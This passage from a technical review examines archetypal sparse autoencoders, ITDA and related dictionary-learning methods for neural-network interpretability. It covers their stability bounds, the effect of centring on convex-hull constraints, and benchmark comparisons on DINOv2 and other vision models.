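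The software that Fel and colleagues released loosens the hull in another way. According to the Kempner Institute's documentation page *Relaxed Archetypal Dictionary*, the library by default learns a positive number that multiplies the dictionary, which puts the atoms in the conic hull of the reference points instead of the convex hull. A companion page, *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)*, recommends turning the multiplier off to keep atoms closer to the data. In a strict A-SAE, the multiplier doesn't change which activations the dictionary can rebuild, since doubling every atom and halving every coefficient gives the same result. But even if $\delta$ is zero, the default settings tie only an atom's direction to the data, so the atom can lie far outside the convex hull.

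Brzozowski and Chung dispute the stability claim, but they note that the construction gives each atom a clear geometric meaning as a combination of representative data points and keeps atoms from growing without limit. A researcher could use the weights in $W$ to trace an atom back to its centroids, and then look at the images in those clusters. This is less practical the more centroids an atom mixes, and the training loss has no term that favours a small number.

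### Storing activations as atoms

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) designed *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* for language models. Its atoms are individual activations rather than mixtures of them. It has no encoder and doesn't use gradient descent. It needs only a rule for writing an activation in terms of stored ones and a rule for deciding when to store another.

The first rule is *matching pursuit*, an algorithm from signal processing. Every atom has length 1, and the algorithm codes an activation $x$ in K steps:

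1. Set the residual, which is the part of $x$ still to be explained, to $x$ itself.
2. Calculate the dot product of the residual with every atom, and pick the atom whose dot product is largest in absolute value.
3. Add this dot product to the atom's coefficient, and subtract the atom times the dot product from the residual.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until K steps are done.

The second rule adds an activation to the dictionary, rescaled to length 1, if the squared length of its final residual is above a threshold $\tau$. SAE users choose the number of atoms directly, but in ITDA that number depends on how much error the user will tolerate, and a lower threshold gives a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues start the dictionary with the most frequent activations. Because they process activations in batches, two similar ones can enter together, so they filter out repeats afterwards.

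This example illustrates both rules with K = 2, $\tau$ = 1 and a single initial atom, d₁ = (1, 0). Three activations arrive one at a time.

- **(5, 0.5).** The dot product with d₁ is 5, which leaves a residual of (0, 0.5). The second step can't improve on this, because the residual is perpendicular to the only atom. The squared error is 0.25, below the threshold, so ITDA doesn't store the activation.
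- **(3, 4).** The dot product with d₁ is 3, and the residual is (0, 4). The squared error is 16, far above the threshold. ITDA divides the activation by its length, 5, and stores it as d₂ = (0.6, 0.8).
- **(2, 4).** The dot products are 2 with d₁ and 4.4 with d₂, so the first step picks d₂ and leaves (2, 4) − 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.64, 0.48). The dot product of this residual with d₁ is −0.64. The second step therefore subtracts 0.64 × d₁ from the reconstruction and leaves (0, 0.48). The squared error is 0.23, and ITDA doesn't store the activation.

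The code for the third activation is −0.64 on d₁ and 4.4 on d₂. Negative coefficients mean that ITDA's reconstructions can leave the conic hull of the data, even though every atom comes from the data. In practice, these departures are usually small. In a dictionary for Llama 3.1 70B, Leask and colleagues found that large negative coefficients made up 0.000743% of the total. They found small coefficients of either sign hard to interpret.

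The code 5 × d₂ − d₁ is better because it rebuilds (2, 4) exactly. Matching pursuit misses this code because it doesn't go back to adjust the 4.4 after picking d₁. A variant called *orthogonal matching pursuit* would find it, because it refits all the selected coefficients after each pick. The version in the Kempner Institute's *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit SAE (OMPSAE)* would not, because it keeps coefficients nonnegative. Leask and colleagues describe the plain algorithm in their text and in their detailed listing of the coding step, but inconsistently name the orthogonal one in their training pseudocode.

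The order of the data affects the dictionary too. If (2, 4) had arrived before (3, 4), ITDA would have stored (2, 4), rescaled to (0.45, 0.89). The activation (3, 4) would then have had a squared error of only 0.16, and ITDA would not have stored it, so the same three activations would have given a different dictionary. With a fixed order and fixed starting atoms the procedure is deterministic, so two runs agree perfectly, but this agreement is not evidence that other data in another order would lead to similar atoms. Leask and colleagues suspect that data ordering could be very important for language models.

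Like the greedy procedure for pure samples in the previous section, ITDA builds its dictionary from data points that the current dictionary explains badly. The greedy procedure searches the whole data set for the worst-explained point at each step, whereas ITDA adds the first point whose error exceeds the threshold. ITDA can therefore process a stream of activations in a single pass, but it isn't guaranteed to find the pure samples even if they exist.

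### What the label on an atom tells

Leask and colleagues label each ITDA atom with the single token it comes from and the text containing that token. This label is available immediately, whereas an SAE atom has no label until somebody studies the inputs that activate it. The ITDA label is certainly correct about where the atom came from, but it may not describe what the atom responds to.

Leask and colleagues discuss three atoms, which they describe as cherry-picked, from a dictionary of 17,939 for layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. One comes from the word "How" at the start of a headline and responds to that word. Another comes from "surprising" and responds to expressions of surprise and amazement. In both cases, the source word is a good guide to what the atom responds to. The third comes from the word "a" in an advertisement for homework help and responds to offers of help, especially to students.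 A reader couldn't infer this from the token alone, and even with the whole text would have to guess which part mattered.

The code of a whole activation can be harder to interpret than a single atom. One example is a token in a medical abstract about robot-assisted surgery on the renal artery. The atoms with the largest coefficients come from other clinical texts, including one about dental implants and one about patients who don't respond to a drug. Atoms with smaller coefficients come from a question about the programming language Python (1.30) and an article about a Lego set (0.85). The Lego atom may represent something the article shares with the abstract, such as a grammatical pattern, but the atom's label doesn't show what it is.

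### The cost of training

Leask and colleagues report that training an ITDA takes about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE, mostly because it uses less data. Their ITDA dictionaries performed best after 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs used for comparison had trained on hundreds of millions. On GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, an ITDA took 8 minutes on average, while an SAE took 2 to 8 hours on comparable hardware, depending on its size. These times imply a large speed-up, of 15 to 60 times, but less than the hundredfold figure in the paper's summary.

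ITDA needs so little computation to train that dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 could be built on a consumer graphics card, with a million activations. At the time, the largest language model with openly available SAEs had 27 billion parameters. But ITDA reconstructs activations much less well than SAEs do on some models. It also moves some of the computation from training to use. An SAE encoder compares an activation with its dictionary once, whereas matching pursuit makes a new comparison with every atom at each step. In the Llama 70B examples, K was 40, so coding one token took 40 rounds of comparisons with almost 18,000 atoms.

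### Later anchored dictionaries

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later archetypal dictionary for DINOv2, with 32,000 atoms trained on 1.4 million ImageNet images. It uses 128,000 centroids as reference points, four times as many as the original experiments. The encoder uses BatchTopK, which applies the sparsity limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more atoms than others. With an average of eight active atoms per token, $R^2$ was above 0.88. $W$ has one weight for each pair of atom and centroid, about 4.1 billion in total, whereas a free dictionary of 32,000 atoms has 25 million numbers. According to the paper, the dictionary starts from random values, whereas the earlier code uses an identity initialization.

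After studying this dictionary, the same team proposed a different account of how the model stores information, in which an activation is a sum of several weighted averages, each over its own small group of archetypes. A patch might be close to "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures. They based this on the model's architecture. An attention head, which moves information between patches, outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the network then adds up the outputs of its heads. The coefficients within each group would sum to one, which would restore the half of archetypal analysis that the A-SAE leaves out. Concepts would be regions near archetypes rather than directions of unlimited length, so an A-SAE, whose codes are unbounded, would be the wrong tool for finding them. The team presents this as a hypothesis and offers indirect evidence, such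 as the smooth, low-dimensional arrangement of the patches within an image.

Archetypal SAEs have been used less on language models. Brzozowski and Chung trained RA-SAEs on the middle layer of Pythia-160m to test the method. They clustered 500,000 tokens into 4,096 centroids, about 122 tokens per centroid, and gave the dictionary 4,096 atoms with $\delta = 1$ and K = 20. Because there are as many atoms as centroids, the dictionary starts as exactly the set of centroids. They also trained a version that keeps the centroids but draws the starting values of $W$ and $\Lambda$ at random for each run, which separates the effect of the hull from that of the starting point.

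### From free atoms to stored activations

The table orders the methods by how closely they tie atoms to the data. It describes the RA-SAE and A-SAE without the optional multiplier.

| Method | Where an atom may lie | Fixed before training | Learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | anywhere | number of atoms, K | atoms, encoder, offset |
| RA-SAE | within δ of the centroids' hull | number of atoms, K, centroids, δ | W, Λ, encoder |
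| A-SAE | in the centroids' hull | number of atoms, K, centroids | W, encoder |
| ITDA | at an observed activation, rescaled to length 1 | K, τ, starting atoms, order of the data | which activations to store |

The centroids are by far the biggest commitment in the table. In Fel and colleagues' main experiments, they are 24.6 million numbers that training can't change, about eight times as many as a free dictionary would contain in total. Their positions depend on the images used for clustering. If a concept is absent from those images, or so rare that k-means merges it into a larger cluster, a strict A-SAE may be unable to give it its own atom, however long it trains. An RA-SAE can recover it only if $\delta$ is large enough to reach the right direction.

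ITDA doesn't depend on a clustering step, and it can add an atom for a rare concept the first time an example of that concept is reconstructed badly. But it never improves an atom after storing it. An SAE atom is learned from many activations, which averages out what is peculiar to each, whereas an ITDA atom is a single activation and keeps any features unrelated to the concept it is meant to represent.

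## Mathematical arguments for and against the constraint

Fel and colleagues defend the A-SAE with four propositions about its dictionary and an informal argument that unconstrained atoms drift away from the data. All four propositions are true, but two would also hold for almost any unconstrained dictionary, and another needs an assumption that real activations rarely meet.

### What the propositions guarantee

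The first proposition describes the design of the A-SAE, which sets $D = WA$, so every atom is a weighted average of the activations in $A$ and lies in their convex hull. A reconstruction is $ZD = (ZW)A$. Since $Z$ and $W$ have no negative entries, neither does $ZW$, and the reconstruction lies in the conic hull. The same holds if centroids replace $A$. If the reference points include every corner of the data's hull, the A-SAE can express as much as one built on all the data, but not necessarily as much as a free dictionary. The proposition doesn't cover the RA-SAE, whose reconstructions can leave the conic hull by up to $\delta$ times the sum of the active coefficients.

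Another proposition bounds the rank of an A-SAE dictionary (the number of independent directions among its atoms) by the rank of the data. Fel and colleagues connect this bound with more structured dictionaries. But DINOv2 activations have 768 coordinates, so no dictionary for them, free or anchored, can have a rank above 768. The bound could matter only if the activations spanned a smaller subspace. Even then, training would push the active atoms of a free dictionary into that subspace, as shown later using the gradient.

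The proposition about distance from the data uses an *OOD score* (for "out of distribution"), which is one minus the cosine similarity between an atom and its closest activation. Suppose all activations have length 1 and those an atom averages are perpendicular to each other. The atom's OOD score is then at most one minus its largest weight. An atom with a weight of 0.9 on one activation scores at most 0.1. But if an atom spreads its weight evenly over 100 perpendicular activations, the bound is 0.99 and the actual score is 0.90. An atom can therefore be in the hull and still be far from every activation. Concentrated weights keep it close to one, but the training loss doesn't reward them.

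The proof requires only that the averaged activations have no negative dot products with each other, so they need not be perpendicular. The bound can fail if some dot products are negative. For an atom that is an equal mix of two activations 160° apart, the bound would require a cosine of at least 0.5 with one of them, but the actual cosine with each is 0.17. Centred data always contain some negative dot products, because each activation's dot products with the whole data set sum to zero and its dot product with itself is positive.

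### The stability bound

The remaining proposition is the one that Fel and colleagues cite for stability. Take two data matrices $A$ and $A'$ that differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and build an archetypal dictionary with $m$ atoms from each. Then

$$\lVert D - D' \rVert_F \;\le\; \sqrt{m}\,\varepsilon \;+\; 2\sqrt{m}\,\min\big(\lVert A \rVert_F, \lVert A' \rVert_F\big),$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

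The first term shrinks to zero as the data sets become equal, but the second does not. For two runs on identical data, the bound is $2\sqrt{m}\,\lVert A \rVert_F$. Any two dictionaries of $m$ unit-length atoms are within $2\sqrt{m}$ of each other, because two unit vectors can't be more than 2 apart. If the activations also have length 1, $\lVert A \rVert_F$ is the square root of their number, about 16,000 for 250 million activations. The proposition's bound is then about 16,000 times looser than the $2\sqrt{m}$ bound, which holds for all unit-length dictionaries, anchored or not.

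The proof splits the difference between the dictionaries into two parts. The first part applies the same weights to slightly different data and is at most $\sqrt{m}\,\varepsilon$. This guarantees stability, but only for two runs that learn the same weights. The second part, which produces the second term, applies different weights to the same data, and the proof assumes these weights could differ as much as any two sets of weights can.

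Suppose, for example, that the data are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the dictionary has one atom. On the same data, one run can return (1, 0) and another (0, 1). Both atoms satisfy the strict constraint, but the stability score is 0. Whether runs agree depends on whether training leads them to similar weights, which the proposition doesn't cover.

In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) prove a stronger theorem for free dictionaries, constrained only in size. They assume that a true dictionary of $m$ atoms generated the data, with at most $K$ atoms active at a time and some noise. Suppose another dictionary of the same size reconstructs every data point to within a small error $\varepsilon$, again with at most $K$ active atoms. They prove that, after reordering and rescaling, each of its atoms is within a constant times $\varepsilon$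 of the corresponding true atom.

Their conditions are on the true dictionary and its codes. In the simplest case, no two different codes with $K$ active atoms may produce the same activation, which rules out the pentagon of five features in two dimensions. The data must also contain many varied examples of enough combinations of atoms. A sufficient number of examples is

$$m(K-1)\binom{m}{K} + m.$$

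The theorem requires 96 examples for six atoms with two active at once, and more than $10^{58}$ for the 4,096 atoms and K = 20 that Brzozowski and Chung used on Pythia-160m. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about a real SAE. It also applies only to dictionaries that fit the data well enough, and gradient descent may not find one. Still, it proves convergence to the true atoms without a hull constraint, while the archetypal bound uses that constraint and doesn't prove convergence to them.

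Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) make a better theoretical case for adding some constraint in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They study features so rare that each mostly appears alone, and approximate the loss by how well an SAE rebuilds each feature by itself. If there are more atoms than features, many combinations of encoder and decoder bring this loss to zero, and some of them recover none of the true features. In an artificial example with four known features, the loss was close to zero even though the learned directions were rotated away from all four.

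However, their analysis doesn't show that the convex hull is the right constraint. In another of their examples, two features at (1, 0) and (0, 1) appear one at a time. One atom at (½, ½) fires for both, and the other atom never fires. The total squared error is 1, but training can stall there because changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the error while the same atom stays active. The bad atom is the midpoint of two activations, so it lies inside their convex hull. A strict A-SAE could therefore stall at the same place, even though both true features are in the data, which is the best possible case for anchoring. Tang and colleagues propose *feature anchoring* instead, which ties some learned features to directions already known to be right. It improved recovery in their experiments, but it needs prior knowledge that a convex hull doesn't provide.

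### Whether free atoms drift from the data

Fel and colleagues base their drift argument on the gradient of the reconstruction error. For codes $Z$ and activations $A$, gradient descent moves the dictionary in the direction

$$\Delta D = \underbrace{Z^\top A}_{\text{pull toward data}} - \underbrace{Z^\top Z D}_{\text{“out-of-data” term}}.$$

The first term is a sum of activations with nonnegative weights. The second depends on the current dictionary, and therefore on its random initialization. Fel and colleagues suggest that the second term may dominate when codes vary a lot, and that this could explain why free atoms end up away from the data and differ between seeds.

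But the two terms are parts of one quantity, $Z^\top(A - ZD)$, which adds up the reconstruction errors of the activations that use each atom. The second term subtracts what the dictionary has already reconstructed. For example, if a single activation is at (2, 0) and an atom at (2, 1) has a coefficient of 1, the first term is (2, 0) and the second is −(2, 1), so the atom moves in the direction (0, −1). The second term, which supposedly causes drift, therefore removes the part of the atom that is absent from the data. Similarly, in any direction perpendicular to all the activations, the first term is zero and the second shrinks the atoms' components toward zero, as long as the atoms are active and the learning rate is not too high.

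Training stops moving the dictionary when the two terms balance. If $Z^\top Z$ is invertible, this happens only at

$$D = (Z^\top Z)^{-1} Z^\top A,$$

the same formula as for semi-NMF. For given codes there is only one such dictionary, and it doesn't depend on the starting atoms. The seed can still affect the result because different starts lead to different codes, but that is also true of an A-SAE, whose encoder starts at random. An exception is a *dead* atom, one that never fires. It gets no gradient, so a free one stays wherever its random start put it, whereas an anchored one stays in the hull. This is a small advantage for anchoring, since a dead atom plays no part in any reconstruction.

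Penalties on the size of the codes don't change the basic picture. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives the best free dictionary when the loss includes such a penalty. With one activation per row, it is

$$D = (\bar Z^\top \bar Z + \lambda I)^{-1} \bar Z^\top \bar A,$$

where the bars mark centred matrices and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. These atoms are again combinations of (centred) activations.

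Dorrell also shows that, with enough atoms, an optimal free dictionary can have one atom for each data point. If two unit-length atoms at (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct an activation at (1, 1), their coefficients sum to 2. A single unit-length atom pointing at the activation needs a coefficient of only 1.41, so it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. In a wide enough dictionary, the penalty therefore pulls free atoms toward the data. Real SAEs are far from that limit, since they have thousands or millions of atoms for far more activations, and a TopK SAE limits the number of active atoms rather than the size of their coefficients. Still, the result shows that free dictionaries don't inherently drift away from the data.

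Fel and colleagues found that free atoms lie farther from individual activations than archetypal atoms do. The formula for $D$ suggests a reason other than drift, which is that a free atom is a combination of activations in which some weights can be negative.

### Features that never appear alone

Negative weights may be exactly what a dictionary needs. Suppose a network has three perpendicular features of length 1, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, and they always appear in pairs. The activations are

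$$x_1 = f_1 + f_2, \qquad x_2 = f_1 + f_3, \qquad x_3 = f_2 + f_3.$$

Subtraction recovers the first feature exactly:

$$f_1 = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3.$$

With the true codes, the formula for a free dictionary gives exactly these weights. A strictly anchored dictionary can't contain $f_1$ at any scale, because in every nonnegative combination of the data the strength of $f_1$ is at most the combined strength of $f_2$ and $f_3$. The closest direction to $f_1$ in the conic hull is $x_1 + x_2 = 2f_1 + f_2 + f_3$, which has a cosine of 0.816 with $f_1$ (an angle of about 35°). The best anchored atoms for the three features have a cosine of 0.83 with each other, although the features are perpendicular. If an auditor added the first atom to an activation to see what $f_1$ does, they would also add $f_2$ and $f_3$, each at half the strength of $f_1$.

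This is another form of the pure-sample condition from the classical theory. If $f_1$ appeared alone even once, it would be in the data and an anchored dictionary could include it. Javadi and Montanari likewise consider strict archetypal analysis appropriate only when pure samples exist.

A free dictionary may not find $f_1$ either. With K = 1, three atoms at $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ rebuild the data perfectly, and both kinds of dictionary can use them. But if the strengths in each pair vary independently between 1 and 3, then with K = 2 and enough data, the only three atoms that rebuild everything exactly are the true features, up to scale and sign. Only the free dictionary can reach them. The anchored dictionary does get closer than before, with the best cosine rising to 0.97, because the data now include activations such as $3f_1 + f_2$.

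How much the constraint costs depends on how well averaging can dilute a feature's companions. Suppose there are $N$ perpendicular features, and every set of $K$ of them can occur with equal strengths. The best weighted average for $f_1$ is the mean of all activations that contain it. Its cosine with $f_1$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (K-1)^2/(N-1)}},$$

whereas a single stored activation, as in ITDA, has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{K}$.

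| Features (N) | Active at once (K) | Best stored activation | Best weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 768 | 8 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| 768 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

These cases are idealized, because features in superposition aren't perpendicular and don't occur in all combinations. Still, they show that hulls and stored activations behave very differently. Averages can get close to a feature that occurs alongside varying sets of other features, but no single activation can if many features are active at once. Averaging can't separate a feature from another that always accompanies it. If $f_1$ never occurs without an equally strong $f_2$, every average that contains $f_1$ contains at least as much $f_2$, and the best possible cosine with $f_1$ is 0.71.

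The table also implies that a low OOD score is weak evidence that the dictionary is correct when many features are active at once, because an atom close to an activation is then far from any single feature. In the last row, the best anchored atom has a cosine of 0.82 with the feature but only 0.27 with the closest activation, so its OOD score is 0.73. The true feature's score is even worse, at 0.78.

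Relaxing the hull constraint helps only if the relaxation is large. In the three-feature example, an RA-SAE atom needs a displacement of 0.71, half the length of an activation, to point along $f_1$. On standardized DINOv2 data, $\delta = 1$ allows a displacement of roughly 4% of an activation's length. In the example, a displacement of 4% raises the best cosine with $f_1$ only from 0.82 to 0.84.

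Researchers on matrix factorization met the same problem before anyone applied archetypal analysis to SAEs. In *Near-Convex Archetypal Analysis*, De Handschutter, Gillis and colleagues (2019) report that archetypal analysis usually fits data poorly because its atoms can't leave the cone of the data points. Their method still builds atoms from data points but allows more flexible linear combinations. Javadi and Montanari use a penalty, so the distance the archetypes move outside the hull depends on the data instead of a fixed $\delta$. *Sparse NMF with Archetypal Regularization* gives a robustness guarantee that every archetype recovered with this kind of soft anchoring is close to a true one.

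### What centring does to the hull

The objection based on paired features assumes that the data lie to one side of the origin. Centring the data makes that assumption false, but it also removes most of the constraint. This claim comes from a short derivation using a classical fact about convex hulls, not from a published result about archetypal SAEs.

Suppose the reference points $c_1, \dots, c_r$ span the space, and some set of strictly positive weights $w_j$ gives $\sum_j w_j c_j = 0$. Because the points span the space, any vector $v$ is a combination $\sum_j a_j c_j$, perhaps with some negative $a_j$. Adding a multiple $t$ of the zero sum leaves $v$ unchanged:

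$$v = \sum_j a_j c_j + t\sum_j w_j c_j = \sum_j (a_j + t\,w_j)\,c_j.$$

For a large enough $t$, no coefficient is negative, so $v$ is in the conic hull. Since $v$ was arbitrary, the conic hull is the whole space. *The geometry and classification of positive frames* (2026) gives the classical criterion behind this result. The origin is in the interior of the convex hull of a spanning set of vectors exactly when every direction has some of the vectors on its positive side and some on its negative side.

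For centroids from k-means on centred data, such positive weights always exist. Once k-means has converged, each centroid is the mean of its cluster, so the average of the centroids weighted by cluster size is the mean of the data, which is zero. The centroids must also span the space, which is easy with 32,000 of them in 768 dimensions.

The centroids from the six-point example in the previous section, (4, 1), (1, 4) and (6, 6), come from clusters of equal size. Their mean is (3.67, 3.67), and subtracting it gives

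$$c_1 = (0.33, -2.67), \qquad c_2 = (-2.67, 0.33), \qquad c_3 = (2.33, 2.33).$$

The direction (−1, 2) was far outside the original wedge. After centring, it equals $c_2 + \tfrac57 c_3$, with no negative weights. The weights sum to 1.71, so (−1, 2) is outside the triangle, but dividing by 1.71 gives an atom at (−0.58, 1.17) that points the same way and is in the triangle. After centring, atoms can therefore point in any direction, and the constraint limits only their length. Because A-SAE codes can be any size, a larger coefficient can make up for a shorter atom.

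On centred data, then, a strict A-SAE can represent any set of atom directions that a free dictionary can. The hull no longer rules out any direction, whether or not it is a true feature, so it doesn't keep atoms pointing toward real data. The guarantee that reconstructions stay in the conic hull also restricts nothing, because that hull is now the whole space. ITDA is an exception because its atoms come from a finite list of stored activations, which still doesn't cover every direction after centring.

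A TopK SAE subtracts a learned offset from its input, but this doesn't centre the reference points, so if k-means ran on uncentred activations, the atoms stay in the uncentred hull whatever the offset. The text and the public code of Fel and colleagues differ on whether the activations were standardized, which includes centring. If the text is right, the constraint in the main experiments didn't exclude any direction. If the code is right, it may have excluded some, although uncentred data can surround the origin too.

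Even when every direction is available, an A-SAE and a free SAE may learn different dictionaries. They can start from different atoms, and they move through the space differently. If $G$ is the gradient with respect to the dictionary and $\eta$ is the learning rate, plain gradient descent on the weights changes the dictionary by

$$\Delta D = -\eta\, G\, C^\top C$$

before the code repairs the weights. A free dictionary changes by just $-\eta\,G$. The extra factor speeds up learning in directions where the centroids vary most. With the three centred centroids above, steps along (1, 1) are 1.8 times as large as equally steep steps along (1, −1). The limit on length also matters if the SAE penalizes large coefficients, because short atoms then cost more to use. These effects might make runs more stable or less so, and only experiments can settle which.

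### The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis

The arguments so far assume that features are directions. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, by Fel and colleagues, proposes the *Minkowski Representation Hypothesis*, which describes activations as sums of weighted averages, each over its own group of archetypes. This hypothesis would give anchoring a better foundation, because if a concept is a region around a landmark in activation space, a point near the data is a natural way to represent it.

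If the $g$ groups have convex hulls $P_1, \dots, P_g$, the space of activations is

$$\mathcal{X} = P_1 \oplus P_2 \oplus \dots \oplus P_g.$$

The symbol ⊕ stands for the *Minkowski sum*, the set of all sums of one point from each hull. The hypothesis also requires each activation to use only a few groups. These two requirements are compatible only if an unused group can contribute zero.

The case for this structure begins with attention, where each head outputs a weighted average of its value vectors. The network applies a linear map to each head's output and adds the results. Linear maps preserve weighted averages, so each head contributes a point in the convex hull of its mapped value vectors, and the layer's output lies in the Minkowski sum of these hulls. The output can reach every point of that sum only if each head can produce every possible pattern of weights.

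This proof doesn't establish a fixed dictionary for the whole model, though. The value vectors come from the patches of the current image, so each image has its own hulls. The network also adds the attention output to what earlier layers computed and passes the result through other layers. Fel and colleagues note that normalization layers aren't simple linear maps, because their scale depends on the input.

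The team reports three empirical signs from the last layer of DINOv2:

- Straight lines between two activations quickly leave the region where data lie, but paths that step between neighbouring activations stay close to it.
- Archetypal analysis with about ten archetypes per image matches the reconstruction error of an SAE.
- Archetypes tend to be active together in blocks, as they would if they belonged to groups.

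The first sign is hard to reconcile with the formula for $\mathcal{X}$. A Minkowski sum of convex sets is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The observation could still fit if the activations fill only part of the sum, or if different inputs use different groups, so that the data form a union of several sums, but it isn't a distinctive prediction of the hypothesis. The second sign comes from comparing archetypes fitted separately to each image with a dictionary shared by all images, and it may mostly reflect how few dimensions the patches of one image occupy. Ordinary features that tend to occur together would also produce blocks. Fel and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say that several other geometries could produce the same patterns.

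Even if the hypothesis is true, archetypes may lie outside the hull of the data. *Minkowski Sum of Polytopes Defined by Their Vertices* (2014) proves that every corner of a sum of two polytopes is the sum of a corner of one and a corner of the other. The extremes of the activations are therefore combinations such as "rabbit plus brown plus fluffy", not "rabbit" alone. The sum of four groups of ten archetypes can have up to 10,000 corners, built from only 40 archetypes.

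For example, suppose one group contains $a_1$ and $a_2$ and another contains $b_1$ and $b_2$, all perpendicular and of length 1, and every activation is a point from the first group plus a point from the second. In any nonnegative combination of activations, the $a$ coefficients and the $b$ coefficients have the same sum, so $a_1$ alone is outside the conic hull. The direction in the hull closest to $a_1$ is that of $a_1 + \tfrac12 b_1 + \tfrac12 b_2$, again with a cosine of 0.816. An anchored dictionary could contain $a_1$ if the second group were sometimes inactive, because $a_1$ would then have a pure sample.

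Centring helps more here than it did in the general case. The average of $a_1 + b_1$ and $a_1 + b_2$ is in the data's hull, and subtracting the overall mean cancels the $b$'s:

$$\Big(a_1 + \tfrac{b_1 + b_2}{2}\Big) - \Big(\tfrac{a_1 + a_2}{2} + \tfrac{b_1 + b_2}{2}\Big) = \tfrac{a_1 - a_2}{2}.$$

The centred hull thus contains the position of $a_1$ relative to the middle of its group. A free dictionary can contain the same vector, so this removes an obstacle to anchoring but gives anchoring no advantage over a free dictionary.

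Any method may be able to recover only the relative positions of archetypes from one layer. Adding a fixed vector to every archetype in one group and subtracting it from every archetype in another leaves all the activations unchanged. The grouping can be ambiguous too. A regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles, one pointing up and one pointing down, and also the sum of three line segments, so the same data could come from two groups of three archetypes or three groups of two. Fel and colleagues prove that such decompositions are generally not unique, and suggest using attention weights and activations from earlier layers to choose between them. An A-SAE uses neither, because it is trained on a single layer's activations.

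## Benchmark results on vision models

Most of the experimental evidence for anchored dictionaries comes from Fel and colleagues' tests on five vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP, ViT, ConvNeXt and ResNet50. They trained dictionaries on each model's ImageNet activations for 50 epochs (passes through the data). One pass gives more than 60 million activations for ConvNeXt, which uses a coarser grid than DINOv2. By default, each dictionary had five atoms per activation dimension, or 10,240 atoms for ConvNeXt. The anchored SAEs used the 32,000 centroids described earlier. The RA-SAE used the same sparsity rule as the TopK SAE, so the two differ only in the dictionary and its starting point.

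No single test covers all five models. The widest range of metrics covers only DINOv2. A test against classifier weights covers ConvNeXt, ResNet50 and ViT, and a test on collages covers every model except ConvNeXt.

### Six methods on DINOv2

For DINOv2, Fel and colleagues compared dictionaries of 2,000 atoms. The codes were 90% zeros, so each activation used about 200 atoms. Besides the methods already described, they included a *vanilla SAE*, which keeps codes sparse by penalizing large coefficients, and a *JumpReLU SAE*, which zeroes any score below a learned threshold. They measured stability over four runs that differed only in random seed.

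| Method | Anchored? | R² | Stability | OOD score | Coherence | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla SAE | no | 0.839 | 0.710 | 0.451 | 0.838 | 86.8 | 363 |
| TopK SAE | no | 0.895 | 0.542 | 0.551 | 0.728 | 141.6 | 372 |
| JumpReLU SAE | no | 0.899 | 0.539 | 0.551 | 0.560 | 128.0 | 371 |
| Semi-NMF | no | 0.674 | 0.925 | 0.430 | 0.999 | 5.4 | 186 |
| Convex NMF | yes | 0.555 | 0.933 | 0.087 | 0.999 | 6.7 | 289 |
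| RA-SAE | yes, relaxed | 0.893 | 0.927 | 0.060 | 0.973 | 5.9 | 310 |

The RA-SAE reconstructs activations almost as well as the TopK SAE and is more stable, scoring 0.93 compared with 0.54. About 2% of its atoms never fire, while the TopK SAE has no dead atoms. Based on stability and reconstruction alone, the RA-SAE is the clear choice from this table.

But semi-NMF has free atoms and is just as stable as the RA-SAE, so a dictionary doesn't need anchoring to get a high stability score. The table also doesn't show that anchoring is enough, because all the RA-SAE runs start from the same dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung tested this confound directly.

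The two NMF methods may have reconstructed poorly more because of how they were trained than because of what they can represent. Semi-NMF allows any atoms and any nonnegative codes, so in principle it could match the TopK SAE's $R^2$ by using the same dictionary and codes (leaving aside any offset), but it reached only 0.674. Fel and colleagues trained both NMF methods by gradient descent with a penalty on the size of the codes, which tends to shrink coefficients below the values that reconstruct best. The low $R^2$ of convex NMF is therefore weak evidence about how much a strict hull constraint worsens reconstruction.

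### Distance from the data

A dictionary's OOD score is one minus the cosine similarity between an atom and its closest activation, averaged over all atoms. Fel and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that the atoms are grounded in the data. The RA-SAE scores 0.060, so its average similarity is 0.94, which corresponds to an angle of about 20°. The TopK SAE's average similarity is 0.45, or about 63°.

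The squared cosine is the share of an activation's squared length that lies along an atom. The highest share for any activation is 88% for a typical RA-SAE atom, compared with 20% for a typical TopK atom.

Whether 20% is a bad result depends on how the network combines features. If $K$ perpendicular, equally strong features are always active at once, even a perfect atom has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with its closest activation, as in the previous section. With five active features, a perfect dictionary has an OOD score of 0.55, the same as the TopK SAE. With 20, it scores 0.78, far worse than any method in the table.

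A dictionary can also get a perfect score of 0 without learning anything. Fel and colleagues note that separable NMF always scores 0 because it takes its atoms from the data. A random sample of 2,000 activations would score 0 too. The score is useful for checking how tightly a constraint holds atoms to the data, but it doesn't measure whether the atoms match the network's features.

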